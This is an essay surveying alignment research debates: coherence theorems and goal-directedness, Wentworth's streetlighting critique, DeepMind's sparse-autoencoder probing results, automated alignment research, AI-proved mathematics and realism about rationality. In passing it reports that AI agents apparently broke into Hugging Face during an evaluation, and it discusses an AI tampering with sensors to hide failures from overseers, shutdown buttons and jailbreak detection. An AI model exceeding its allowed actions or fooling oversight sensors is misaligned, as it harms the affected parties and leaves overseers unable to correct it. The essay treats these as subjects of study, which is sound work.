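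Other defenders think coherence still makes goals more likely, even if it doesn't guarantee them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence pushes agents towards having goals. A commenter under Shah's post suggested this could happen because any part of an AI system that pursues goals will tend to get rid of behaviour that doesn't serve them. This is a plausible prediction about how minds develop, but it doesn't follow from the four axioms.

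Yudkowsky addressed the argument in a 2026 comment on Shah's post. He wrote that almost any training process that grades an AI on later results will penalise going round in circles, as evolution did in animals, so a strange preference for circular histories wouldn't survive. He cited a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says its agents probably carried out the break-in during an evaluation. Yudkowsky thinks agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to manage it.

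Another commenter answered that arguing that AI is dangerous requires a reason to think AI systems will care about outcomes, as well as an argument about what such systems would do. Yudkowsky's point about training provides that reason, and the commenter accepted it because developers already reward models for results that a program can check. But this is a claim about developers and is not part of any coherence theorem. The commenter imagined a pretend stock market in a classroom where the pupils only want prices to match their favourite numbers, so nobody would take the easy profits available. A defender replied that these pupils would soon run out of money and leave the market to consistent traders. That seems right if anyone in the class is trying to make money, so the dispute again depends on what developers reward.

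Shah has moved in the same direction. He later said he had become more optimistic that deep reinforcement learning could produce powerful AI, and so thought such systems were more likely to be goal-directed.

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes a different step. The post lists many theorems that people cite as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. None of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention such strategies. The "Dutch book" arguments do, but they concern an agent's beliefs and don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

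Completeness is the weak point. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer either. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has what the post calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness, and no utility function can represent its preferences. If the agent has the egg, a trader might offer to swap it for the album, and then offer the egg back for the album plus a dollar. The agent could accept both trades and lose a dollar. But it can protect itself by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule never makes it act against its preferences if they are transitive and it can foresee the trades. An intelligent agent could therefore have gaps in its preferences without ever losing money this way.

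One commenter on the 2023 post called its title plainly wrong, because the theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence. The commenter also considered completeness a reasonable assumption. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gives a proof, but for a setting without uncertainty. The proof fails if the agent is unsure what state the world is in, as any real agent would be.

The debate has since moved away from these theorems. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) bases its argument on how people might build a superintelligence, in particular one that learns by reinforcement in a "brain-like" way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give agents similar reasons to seek power, establishes it strongly enough to show that AI threatens humanity. (Other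 researchers have proved theorems about power-seeking itself, using further assumptions.)

This history only partly supports the critics of precision. It is good evidence that people can spend more than a decade treating a claim as certain because of a theorem that doesn't support it. But the 2023 post attributes the error to a lack of precision. Anyone who had tried to say exactly which theorem they meant would have found that it didn't exist, and Shah's refutation was itself a small piece of mathematics.

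There is less evidence that the mistake led anyone to worse questions. Soares and colleagues studied a shutdown button for a utility maximiser, and if real systems turn out not to resemble utility maximisers, that problem will be less important than it seemed. But they might have chosen the same model for convenience even if nobody had mentioned coherence.

### The appearance of rigour

Altair's critic thinks formal work can mislead people even when nobody misreads a theorem. Toy models of agents are easier to study because they leave out the architecture, the training data and the software around the model, but those details may well decide how the first powerful AI systems behave. The critic believes that the mathematics then makes unsupported predictions about those systems look respectable. The critic is sometimes half-tempted to call all alignment work that isn't about current methods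 streetlighting, meaning research on what is easy to study rather than what matters. Wentworth and others more often make that accusation against experiments on existing models.

The critic also quotes Soares, who expects the first minds people build to be a tangle of parts with no separate component for the goal. A theory too tidy for humans and current models would probably not fit such a system either. In the same discussion, someone working on agent foundations wrote that the aim was a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and another critic asked for examples. These objections are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to predict arbitrary agents, but less serious for Bensinger's case, which rests on deconfusion.

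A commenter who once gave a talk on agent foundations suggested questions that the field's theories should help answer if they apply to every agent, such as whether ChatGPT uses one of its decision theories, or whether the ways Gemini updates its beliefs match any of the field's theories of learning. The commenter knew of a few papers that began to address such questions, but they mostly gave a language model puzzles and recorded its replies, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency. Serious attempts to answer these questions would be a fair test of the theories' relevance, and even a failure would help if it showed why the mathematics doesn't fit.

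The Tokyo comment appeared under a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The post compares agent foundations to continental philosophy, and mainly to the work of Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who built on Freud and expressed his theories in graphs and algebraic symbols. Working out what the graphs and symbols mean can be fun, and using them makes a student feel clever. But the author, who studied French thought at college and came to alignment recently, thinks that piling theory on theory like this predicts little about the world, and that alignment researchers risk doing the same.

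The post's example is Andrew Critch's 2022 series on boundaries. Critch starts with whether an employee manages to keep work out of private life, and later formalises a boundary using an approximate version of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings, so that anyone who knows their values can learn nothing more about the inside by examining the outside. The post praises the series but raises the concern that Critch turned a metaphor into mathematics and made an approximate idea too precise. That is possible, but the post gives no example of a boundary that the definition gets wrong, so it is hard to tell whether the formal concept has replaced the original one or just made it clearer.

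The author was more troubled by vagueness. Some predictions of disaster depend on a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow whatever kept it safe. The author complained that Soares and others never specify this properly, that much of the field argues by metaphor in a style inherited from Yudkowsky, and that writers use labels such as "speculative" as permission to say whatever they like. One commenter asked who, apart from the people around MIRI, was supposed to be averse to evidence and rigorous justification. Another listed several researchers, including Kosoy and Christiano, as counterexamples to the claim about style.

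One reader pointed out that the post accuses the field both of too little rigour and of too much concern for it, and objected that the post couldn't use one comparison for both complaints. The reader thought analytic philosophy would be a better comparison for formalism that is detached from reality, and continental philosophy a better one for hand-waving. The complaints are compatible if they concern different kinds of rigour, since a researcher can check every line of a proof and still neglect what Olteanu and colleagues call conceptual rigour.

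In the post series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 warns against reading much into agreement with complaints like these. A supporter and an opponent of agent foundations can both say it contains a lot of bunk. The supporter expects failed attempts in a young field and wants to discard them, whereas the opponent thinks there is no such field and wants to turn whatever is useful into experiments. Fernand0 thinks neither should accept the compromise that the field needs more empirical grounding.

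### Questions that nobody can state yet

All the critics assume that researchers had a better question available. Defenders of precision can reply that a question nobody can state precisely may not yet be a question. Altair's critic quotes a possible example from Conor Leahy, who discusses "metaphilosophy", roughly the study of how to do philosophy correctly. Leahy doubts that people who use the word mean anything coherent by it. If they don't, a researcher who drops the subject because it is hard to define loses nothing.

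The twitching robot example counts against this reply. Shah admitted that he was relying on fuzzy intuitions about what counts as goal-directed, but readers could see that the robot wasn't goal-directed, and that was enough to show that the theorem didn't address their question. So researchers can understand a concept well enough to reject a bad definition of it before they have a good one.

A defender of precision can answer that the robot is an easy case. Under the same post, one commenter wrote that a chess program seems fully goal-directed, while a post from February 2026 is titled *Chess bots do not have goals*. Both writers can read a chess program's code to see exactly what it does, so watching it play more games won't settle the matter. They need to say what they mean by "goal" before they can tell whether they disagree about chess programs or only about the word.

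## The case that ease of checking, not precision, decides what gets studied

Defenders and critics of formal work have mostly argued about what mathematics does to alignment research. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) instead blames the fact that, in mathematics and experiments alike, progress is much easier to see on some problems than on others. He opens with the joke behind the word "streetlighting", about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would mature as a science and speed up, but by December 2024 he had given up that hope because he thought most people in AI safety had settled on easy problems instead of the ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

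On this view, streetlighting may be even more common among researchers who test current models than among those who prove theorems, because the tests give quick results and far more people run them.

### How easy problems win

Wentworth's main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob. Both have just finished computer science degrees, and each gets a small grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is making no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws. He gets some toy results and a feeling of progress,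 so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

Alice judged her situation correctly. If she had stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed that she had produced nothing. Funders can easily see that Bob has results, but nobody can easily measure whether those results make human survival more likely. To take invented numbers, suppose 50 newcomers start on each kind of problem, and each year 80% of those on easy problems continue but only 20% of those on hard ones. After three years, about 26 people are still working on the easy problems and probably nobody on the hard ones. Most of the field ends up working on easy problems even if no newcomer picks a problem because it is easy.

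Wentworth points out that the process would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. So the fact that most researchers work on tractable problems is no evidence that they are wrong to do so. Evidence for that has to come from arguments about the problems themselves, which Wentworth deliberately leaves to other posts.

A third newcomer, Carol, also starts working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that a powerful AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases people would see nothing wrong, so they couldn't learn from the failure or train the system to avoid it. Carol wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, but she sees nowhere to begin and within seconds goes back to something easier. Wentworth thinks she turns away before she has a justification for doing so. She may later say that the problem is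 impossible without a simplifying assumption, that partial progress is still useful, or that near-term AIs will do the rest. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as valuable.

Carol's story is harder to assess than Alice's and Bob's. Each of her justifications could be a good one, and Wentworth expects someone who has to give one up to come up with another. That makes it difficult for a researcher who isn't flinching to prove it. Wentworth admits that the post is unfair to the people it describes.

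Commenters disagreed about how common researchers like Carol are. One doubted that any exist, since researchers win respect by pointing out new difficulties such as sensor tampering. Another had met between 100 and 200 AI safety people in about two years, and said the vast majority were doing comfortable work with visible results. A third thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that seemed useful for the main problem. These estimates can't show how common such researchers are, because the commenters know different people and have no agreed way to classify their work.

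Wentworth also describes a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two respected thinkers and adopts the ideas of the one whose views seem more compatible with racing. The executive selects this strategy for convenience, and it might be no easier to check than the other, so ease of checking can't fully explain what companies study.

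### Tractability as a good reason

One commenter replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible attention to tractability. In the commenter's view, the "core hard problems" on researchers' lists are often just observations that something is missing, such as that nobody knows what is going on inside a neural network, and these don't tell anyone what to do next. The commenter contrasted them with Fermat's last theorem and with unlearning, the problem of editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. People can work on those because someone has stated what a solution would be. The commenter therefore thinks that researchers solve hard problems by turning them into well-defined ones.

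Two of Carol's justifications are also standard ways to attack a hard problem. Mathematicians and engineers often add an assumption to understand a problem better, or solve an easier version first. The commenter accepts that someone still has to solve the hard version eventually. Carol's case looks bad here because assuming that the sensors are reliable removes the whole difficulty, so a solution to her simplified problem may not help with the original. If she assumed instead that the AI has only two sensors, tampering would still be possible. Wentworth's complaint is fair when the simplification removes what made the problem important, and outsiders can check this without guessing at anyone's motives.

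The same commenter worried more about perseveration, which means sticking with an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so many of them must be wrong, and those who refuse to change direction may waste years. The commenter guessed that decision theory once took up about 30% of researchers' time, and thought this was too much. According to the commenter, MIRI's leaders believed around 2012 that several problems needed solving, and concentrated on decision theory because it was the one they could best hire people for. If that is true, MIRI's most formal work was also partly streetlighting.

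People also disagree about whether the field has enough time. A commenter who largely agreed with Wentworth thought the field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working outwards from easy ones, but would take far too long. Someone who expects powerful AI in thirty years could accept Wentworth's description of the field and see little reason for the field to change.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, who he says can find a way to start on the hard problems, and letting them form their own community. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* objected that the post was wrong about the technical background of people already entering the field and was mostly a complaint about other researchers' taste. The commenter who defended tractability thought talented people respond to bad incentives like everyone else. Another reviewer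 found the account of streetlighting insightful, but thought researchers with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the problem.

### What happens when nobody has to check

Even if easily checked work has too much influence, alignment researchers may not do better by caring less about checking. A commenter on a post about academia and industry argued that LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, lack machine learning's established standards of rigour. The commenter had heard that, as a result, trends, personality and celebrity have too much influence over which research people admire.

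The commenter listed things a newcomer benefits from doing in such a field: announcing new research directions, inventing terms, using mathematics that impresses readers but is too low-level to support a useful claim, relying on philosophical insight without experiments, and winning the approval of insiders. The damage might be limited because most people in the field think its success matters more than anything else, so they may be reluctant to draw attention away from better work to advance their careers.

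This is partly hearsay, but it describes a real risk for Wentworth's proposal. A separate community that valued hard problems above visible results would still have to decide whose work to fund. If its members couldn't check the work, they would probably rely on reputation and favour the questions that well-known people found interesting.

### Sparse autoencoders

In one well-documented case, experimental researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded that they had relied on the wrong metrics. The team studies what happens inside language models. In April 2024 Google DeepMind reported that the team's two main goals were to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models and to do further basic research on the autoencoders.

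At each layer, a language model represents the text it is reading as a long list of numbers called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of items from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ a₁ × (item 1) + a₂ × (item 2) + …, with nearly every a equal to zero

Researchers call the items "latents" and hope that each one stands for something people can recognise, such as violence or a question mark. A typical training method minimises

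reconstruction error + λ × (number of latents in use)

where λ determines how strongly the method favours short sums. Both terms are exact, and researchers could go on improving the trade-off between them for as long as they liked. But nobody had a list of the concepts that a language model really uses, so nobody could check the dictionary against the truth.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about a parallel project, reports that most studies relied on proxies such as reconstruction error and the effect on the model's predictions, and that relatively few rigorously compared sparse autoencoders with standard methods.

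Another common measure was automatic interpretability. A language model reads passages that activate a latent, writes an explanation of the latent, and uses that explanation to predict how strongly the latent will respond to other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. Researchers usually averaged this score over all latents, but Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of the DeepMind team, point out that such an average can be misleading. If 9,000 out of 10,000 latents each detect one particular pair of words and score 1, while the other 1,000 score 0, the average is 0.9. But if the word-pair latents account for only 1% of all activity, an average weighted by activity is 0.01.

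In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported results on a practical task, detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to cooperate), and some alarming prompts included instructions that made them harmless, such as a request to count the words. The important test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that the detectors had never seen. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data.

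The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The team scored detectors by the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one latent couldn't fit the training data. A detector using about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

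A further test suggested one reason. The team trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This changed the probes' scores by at most 0.0024 on familiar test prompts, but on unfamiliar prompts it lowered them by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and 0.039 with the retrained one. The reconstruction was leaving out information that the task needed, and reconstruction error measures only how much information is missing, not whether a task needs it.

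The team deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and turned to other methods. Smith and colleagues say their own result wouldn't have been enough to justify this, but several other groups had found similar things. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match the autoencoders even at tasks where they had first looked promising, such as identifying poor-quality data. In 2026 Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

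The DeepMind comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. The team had used them to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. Removing this clue and others like it helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues still think sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring data and investigating puzzling behaviour, and are now unsure whether even a perfect one should have beaten the probe. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga discusses a study in which automatic interpretability seemed to work as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. agarriga takes this mainly as a sign that the scoring method is bad, and remains hopeful about the autoencoders.

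This is good evidence that experimenters can spend a long time improving an exact number that is a poor measure of what they want. No theorem was involved, so a taste for mathematics can't explain it. But the team discovered the problem through another exact number, from a test that sparse autoencoders could fail. The remedy was a more relevant measurement against a strong rival method. The team demoted sparse autoencoders about a year after making them its main goal, whereas people misread the coherence theorems for more than a decade.

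Wentworth might not be impressed by the new direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), by the leader of the DeepMind team, describes replacing the aim of complete understanding with measurable tasks that are connected to safety goals and that researchers can test on today's models. Detecting harmful requests is useful now, but a score of 0.999 doesn't show whether a linear probe would detect deception by a far more capable system. The team's new tasks may be both easier to check and more relevant to safety, but their relevance is not easy to measure.

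### Which research AI systems can take over

Checking matters even more when AI systems do the research, because developers need to tell good work from bad to train and use those systems. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only check whether a number improves, such as how often a model flatters its users. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they also have to interpret results and decide what to try next, but experiments or formal proofs can show when they are wrong. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. In alignment, this includes identifying threats, planning overall strategy and judging whether the evidence shows that a system is safe.

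Agent foundations doesn't fit neatly into one of these groups. A computer can check a proof about ideal agents, but Carlsmith counts formalizing alignment concepts as conceptual work. So a machine could verify every theorem while people still disagreed about whether the field's definition of an agent was good.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a poor one with conceptual research, where disagreements tend to persist. He is therefore most hopeful about automating experimental work. He also expects this automation to help with conceptual research, for example by testing ways for people to supervise AIs on questions they can't answer themselves. If he is right, starting with work that is easy to check could be the quickest way to get to the conceptual research.

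Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how far automation at Anthropic had got by August. They gave AI agents ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small model and shared their results, for up to 48 hours. Each attempt got about half an hour on one processor. Several benchmarks measured every fault, and for each benchmark the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

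(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. If they closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another, they would score √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, lower than the ordinary average of 0.5. This discourages agents from neglecting one benchmark to do well on another. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on just one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

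The best methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents never saw. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The 28 human researchers had all worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also found that the agents performed no differently when they started from a human idea.

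That last result concerns the choice of method, since people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say they picked this kind of work partly because public benchmarks exist for it, and they contrast it with problems that are harder to judge, such as eliciting latent knowledge. So the agents were not working on Alice's problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have no target when a fault is new or rare and has no benchmark. Within the chosen problems, the agents also tended to follow the existing literature. For flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed were variations on a single approach.

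In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that deciding which research directions deserve resources is one of the tasks where human judgement is unreliable and hard to check. They give the example of physicists who believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. Experiments eventually corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance if the decisive experiment is the release of a dangerous system.

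### When proofs become cheap

Pure mathematics gives an idea of what happens when AI systems can do much of a field's checkable work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts.

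Ease of checking helps to explain why companies chose mathematics. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sebastian Bubeck of OpenAI says that mathematical problems are clearly stated and that nobody argues about whether an answer is right. The October release was harder to check. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* says that a computer can verify only about 300 of the results, and that people may need years to check everything. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician would have binned one of the papers as a journal editor because he couldn't understand it. If assessing each manuscript took a specialist a week, one person would need nearly fourteen years to assess them all.

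Many mathematicians also worry about what all this proving is for. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said in a lecture on 9 October that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful" to mathematics in the long run. Tao sees solving problems as a means to broader ends, as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains. More than two dozen Fields medallists had already made a similar complaint in an open letter, which Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes. For a long time, an open problem was a good target because people usually had to understand something new to solve it. If a machine solves the problem with an unreadable proof, mathematicians don't gain that understanding.

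In one respect, proofs that machines can produce easily would help alignment less than they help mathematics, because alignment researchers have no long list of good questions to start from. OpenAI had such a list because mathematicians had spent decades or centuries deciding which problems were worth solving. If a machine supplied the proof for Kosoy's Plan A, alignment researchers would still need the right definition of alignment.

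Fast automated proof also changes the argument against formal work. Proving a theorem with a 5% chance of mattering looks like a bad use of a talented person's year, but a much better use of three hours of computing, since a thousand such theorems should include about 50 that matter. Somebody still has to find those 50, and the people best able to do it are the same ones whose time was already scarce. So for formal questions, choosing what to prove and recognising which results matter seem to be becoming the main bottleneck.

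Researchers may not move to that bottleneck. Wentworth's selection process would still favour whoever had the most results, and someone directing a thousand agents towards a benchmark would have a great many. Chen and colleagues have a related worry, that alignment may improve more slowly than AI capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Nobody has yet measured whether automation moves people towards the neglected questions or away from them. Data on how alignment teams spend the time their agents save would help answer this.

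AI agents might eventually help choose what gets studied, too. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a benchmark, which would automate the work of making hard problems well defined. Bowkis and colleagues warn that measures designed by AI agents are more likely than human ones to have flaws that people don't notice, and that every later study optimising for such a measure would inherit its flaws. Human researchers designed the measures for sparse autoencoders, and the DeepMind team found the measures' weaknesses by trying the autoencoders on a task where success was easy to recognise. There may be no such task for testing a benchmark of a fault that appears only in systems more capable than people.

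## Whether intelligent agents have a precise theory, and how exact it must be

How useful it is to prove theorems about ideal agents depends partly on what intelligence is like. If a few equations describe it, as Newton's describe the motion of the planets, researchers could eventually learn a lot about real agents by studying simplified ones. But they could prove theorems for decades without learning much about the systems they worry about if intelligence is a collection of tricks that each suit a particular task.

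People on both sides have often confused the question of whether a precise theory of intelligent agents exists with the question of how exact a theory would have to be to help people build safe AI. Someone who is sure that no precise theory exists may still think a rough one would prevent some serious mistakes.

### Momentum and fitness

According to Issa Rice's notes on the debate, *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He explained it by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write exact equations for momentum, which is mass times velocity, and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is roughly an organism's ability to leave descendants. Biology makes little sense without it, but no biologist can write a simple equation for a hedgehog's fitness in terms of its traits. Ngo thought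 this was more than a gap in biologists' knowledge, because a full account of the animal's fitness would have to describe its whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, while Ngo expected it to be more like fitness. He said this view was closely tied to his doubts about agent foundations. A realist finds it natural to think that there is an ideal decision theory, that advanced AI will probably be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are very bad even if they never cause harm.

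The essay grew out of an argument about morality between Ngo and a friend. Ngo said evolution had given people a jumble of moral intuitions, so they could accept a few contradictions among them. His friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 (3 × 17) is prime and adopting it as an axiom. The friend also thought such a contradiction would wreck a much more intelligent version of Ngo's mind. Ngo thought a much smarter mind might still be a collection of loosely connected parts, as human minds are, and that there might be no single correct way to scale up his own.

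His main reason was that every example of intelligence so far, including humans, animals and neural networks, is messy. He also thought that most things resist formalisation, so anyone who expects intelligence to be an exception needs a reason. He acknowledged that human minds can handle many problems evolution never prepared them for, which might suggest that they share a simple general principle. But he argued that an animal can also thrive in an unfamiliar habitat, and that doesn't make its fitness any easier to formalise.

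Rohin Shah took a similar view in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He placed himself much closer to the economist Robin Hanson, who sees intelligence as a collection of methods for particular tasks, than to anyone who expects a neat formula. He also doubted that arguing would settle the matter, since he had read the realists' arguments and found them unconvincing.

### What mathematics can do with a messy concept

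Several people replied that fitness was a bad example, because biologists have a rather good mathematical theory of it. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher who had once been an intern at MIRI, mentioned the Price equation. In its simplest form it is

change in average trait = (covariance of trait and number of offspring) / (average number of offspring)

Suppose half the birds on an island have 10 mm beaks and leave one chick each, the other half have 12 mm beaks and leave three each, and every chick inherits its parent's beak length exactly. The covariance between beak length and number of chicks is 23 − 22 = 1. Dividing by the average number of chicks, 2, shows that the average beak should increase by 0.5 mm, from 11 mm to 11.5 mm. Averaging over the chicks gives the same answer, (10 + 3 × 12)/4 = 11.5.

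The equation is exact, but biologists have to count the chicks on the island before using it, and it doesn't explain why long beaks help. So Ngo was right that biologists can't calculate a bird's fitness from its traits, and his critics were right that they can do a lot of exact mathematics once they have measured fitness. Filan expected a theory of rationality to work similarly. He thought it would be about as neat as electromagnetism, which engineers can apply only after measuring their materials' properties. If he learned that the best possible theory was only as precise as explanations of why England industrialised first, he would become less interested in learning theory and more interested in experiments on deep learning.

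Vanessa Kosoy argued that a whole class can have a simple theory even if individual examples are messy. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but planetary physics can explain which shapes of continent are possible. A human brain is likewise one arbitrary mind, with quirks that come from evolution and from being made of cells. Kosoy also thought there had to be a simple theory of rationality because people use rationality to decide which physical theories to believe, which makes it in some sense more fundamental than physics. That argument seems less convincing, because something could underlie all human knowledge without being simple.

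Another commenter had once agreed with Kosoy but changed his mind after reading Ngo's essay. He pointed out that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one takes about n^2.4. If the best ways of thinking are like this, an excellent mind could be too complicated for anyone to prove much about. Kosoy answered that mathematicians could still have a good theory of how fast a method can be and how complicated it has to become.

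An example that Shah gave in his interview for another purpose seems to point the other way. A program for noughts and crosses could follow a list of rules, such as taking the centre square and blocking an opponent who has two in a row. Or it could use minimax, which works through every possible continuation and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. Minimax is easier to describe than a long list of rules, and it never loses. But the program can examine every continuation only because there are at most 9! = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board. In a larger game it would need messy shortcuts.

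AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, is simple for much the same reason. Ngo didn't count it as a simple theory of intelligence, just as he wouldn't count physics as a simple theory of biology. So the realists have to show that a neat theory exists for agents with limited computing power.

Even AIXI depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. It gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of a program that expresses the hypothesis in that language. If a hypothesis takes 20 bits in one language and 30 in another, its weight changes by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, thought a realistic theory would depend on details like these, and on the agent's hardware too. Filan found the dependence troubling and hoped to find a way round it.

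### Demski's reply

In 2020 Demski wrote that he didn't like Ngo's essay because it misdescribed the people it criticised. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and that if he became far more sceptical about how "real" rationality is, his view of how much MIRI's research matters would hardly change. Biologists study fitness without worrying about how real it is. He compared MIRI to someone telling biologists that they should want to invent the theory of evolution, and its critics to people answering that biologists didn't need to know about evolution.

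Shah preferred a different comparison. Someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, rather than what makes animals evolutionarily fit, however fascinating that may be. He struggled to think of any way mathematical insight into fitness affects ordinary people. One suggestion was the advice not to take antibiotics unnecessarily. Shah thought doctors would have discovered this anyway, but more slowly and after more deaths. He accepted that even a rough theory is valuable if people have to get something right the first time, as many alignment researchers fear they will. He still wasn't convinced that MIRI had the right approach.

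After reading Demski's reply, Ngo dropped the claim that a concept nobody can formalise isn't real. He now objected that some useful concepts stop making sense when people push them to the limit. One animal can be fitter than another, but it isn't clear what a perfectly fit animal would be, or whether it would live forever or have infinitely many children. Ngo thought perfect rationality might be just as incoherent, and that MIRI was mostly studying intelligence at this limit.

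Demski partly agreed, and said agent foundations was already moving away from the limit. His example was logical induction, MIRI's method for handling logical uncertainty. It is about how a limited reasoner improves, although it still needs an enormous amount of computing. He described the general approach as starting with idealised rationality and dragging it down to earth.

Ngo replied that this wouldn't get far if the starting point was incoherent. Demski answered that the starting point had already proved useful. Probability theory began with idealised bets in games of chance, and statisticians now use it all the time. That is a good defence of probability theory, but it is less clear that AIXI will become useful in the same way.

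### Ngo changes his mind

Ngo was still asking for evidence when he debated Yudkowsky in late 2021. MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* reproduces part of the exchange. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's theory of consequentialism, which concerns the kind of planning that powerful AI would have to do, had made any impressive predictions in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test for such an abstract idea. He argued that nobody would have asked Newton to prove that calculus was powerful by producing a valuable object made with it, and that people should instead ask how anyone knows that the real thing resembles the abstraction.

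Ngo said he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense at all. Yudkowsky had it in his head and Ngo didn't, so Ngo couldn't distinguish it from a suggestive metaphor. Successful predictions would have helped him do so. He thought people need to be careful even with evolutionary theory, because it is easy to misapply to culture. His request for predictions seems fair, because a researcher who can't yet explain a theory to a sympathetic critic needs some other way to show that it has definite content.

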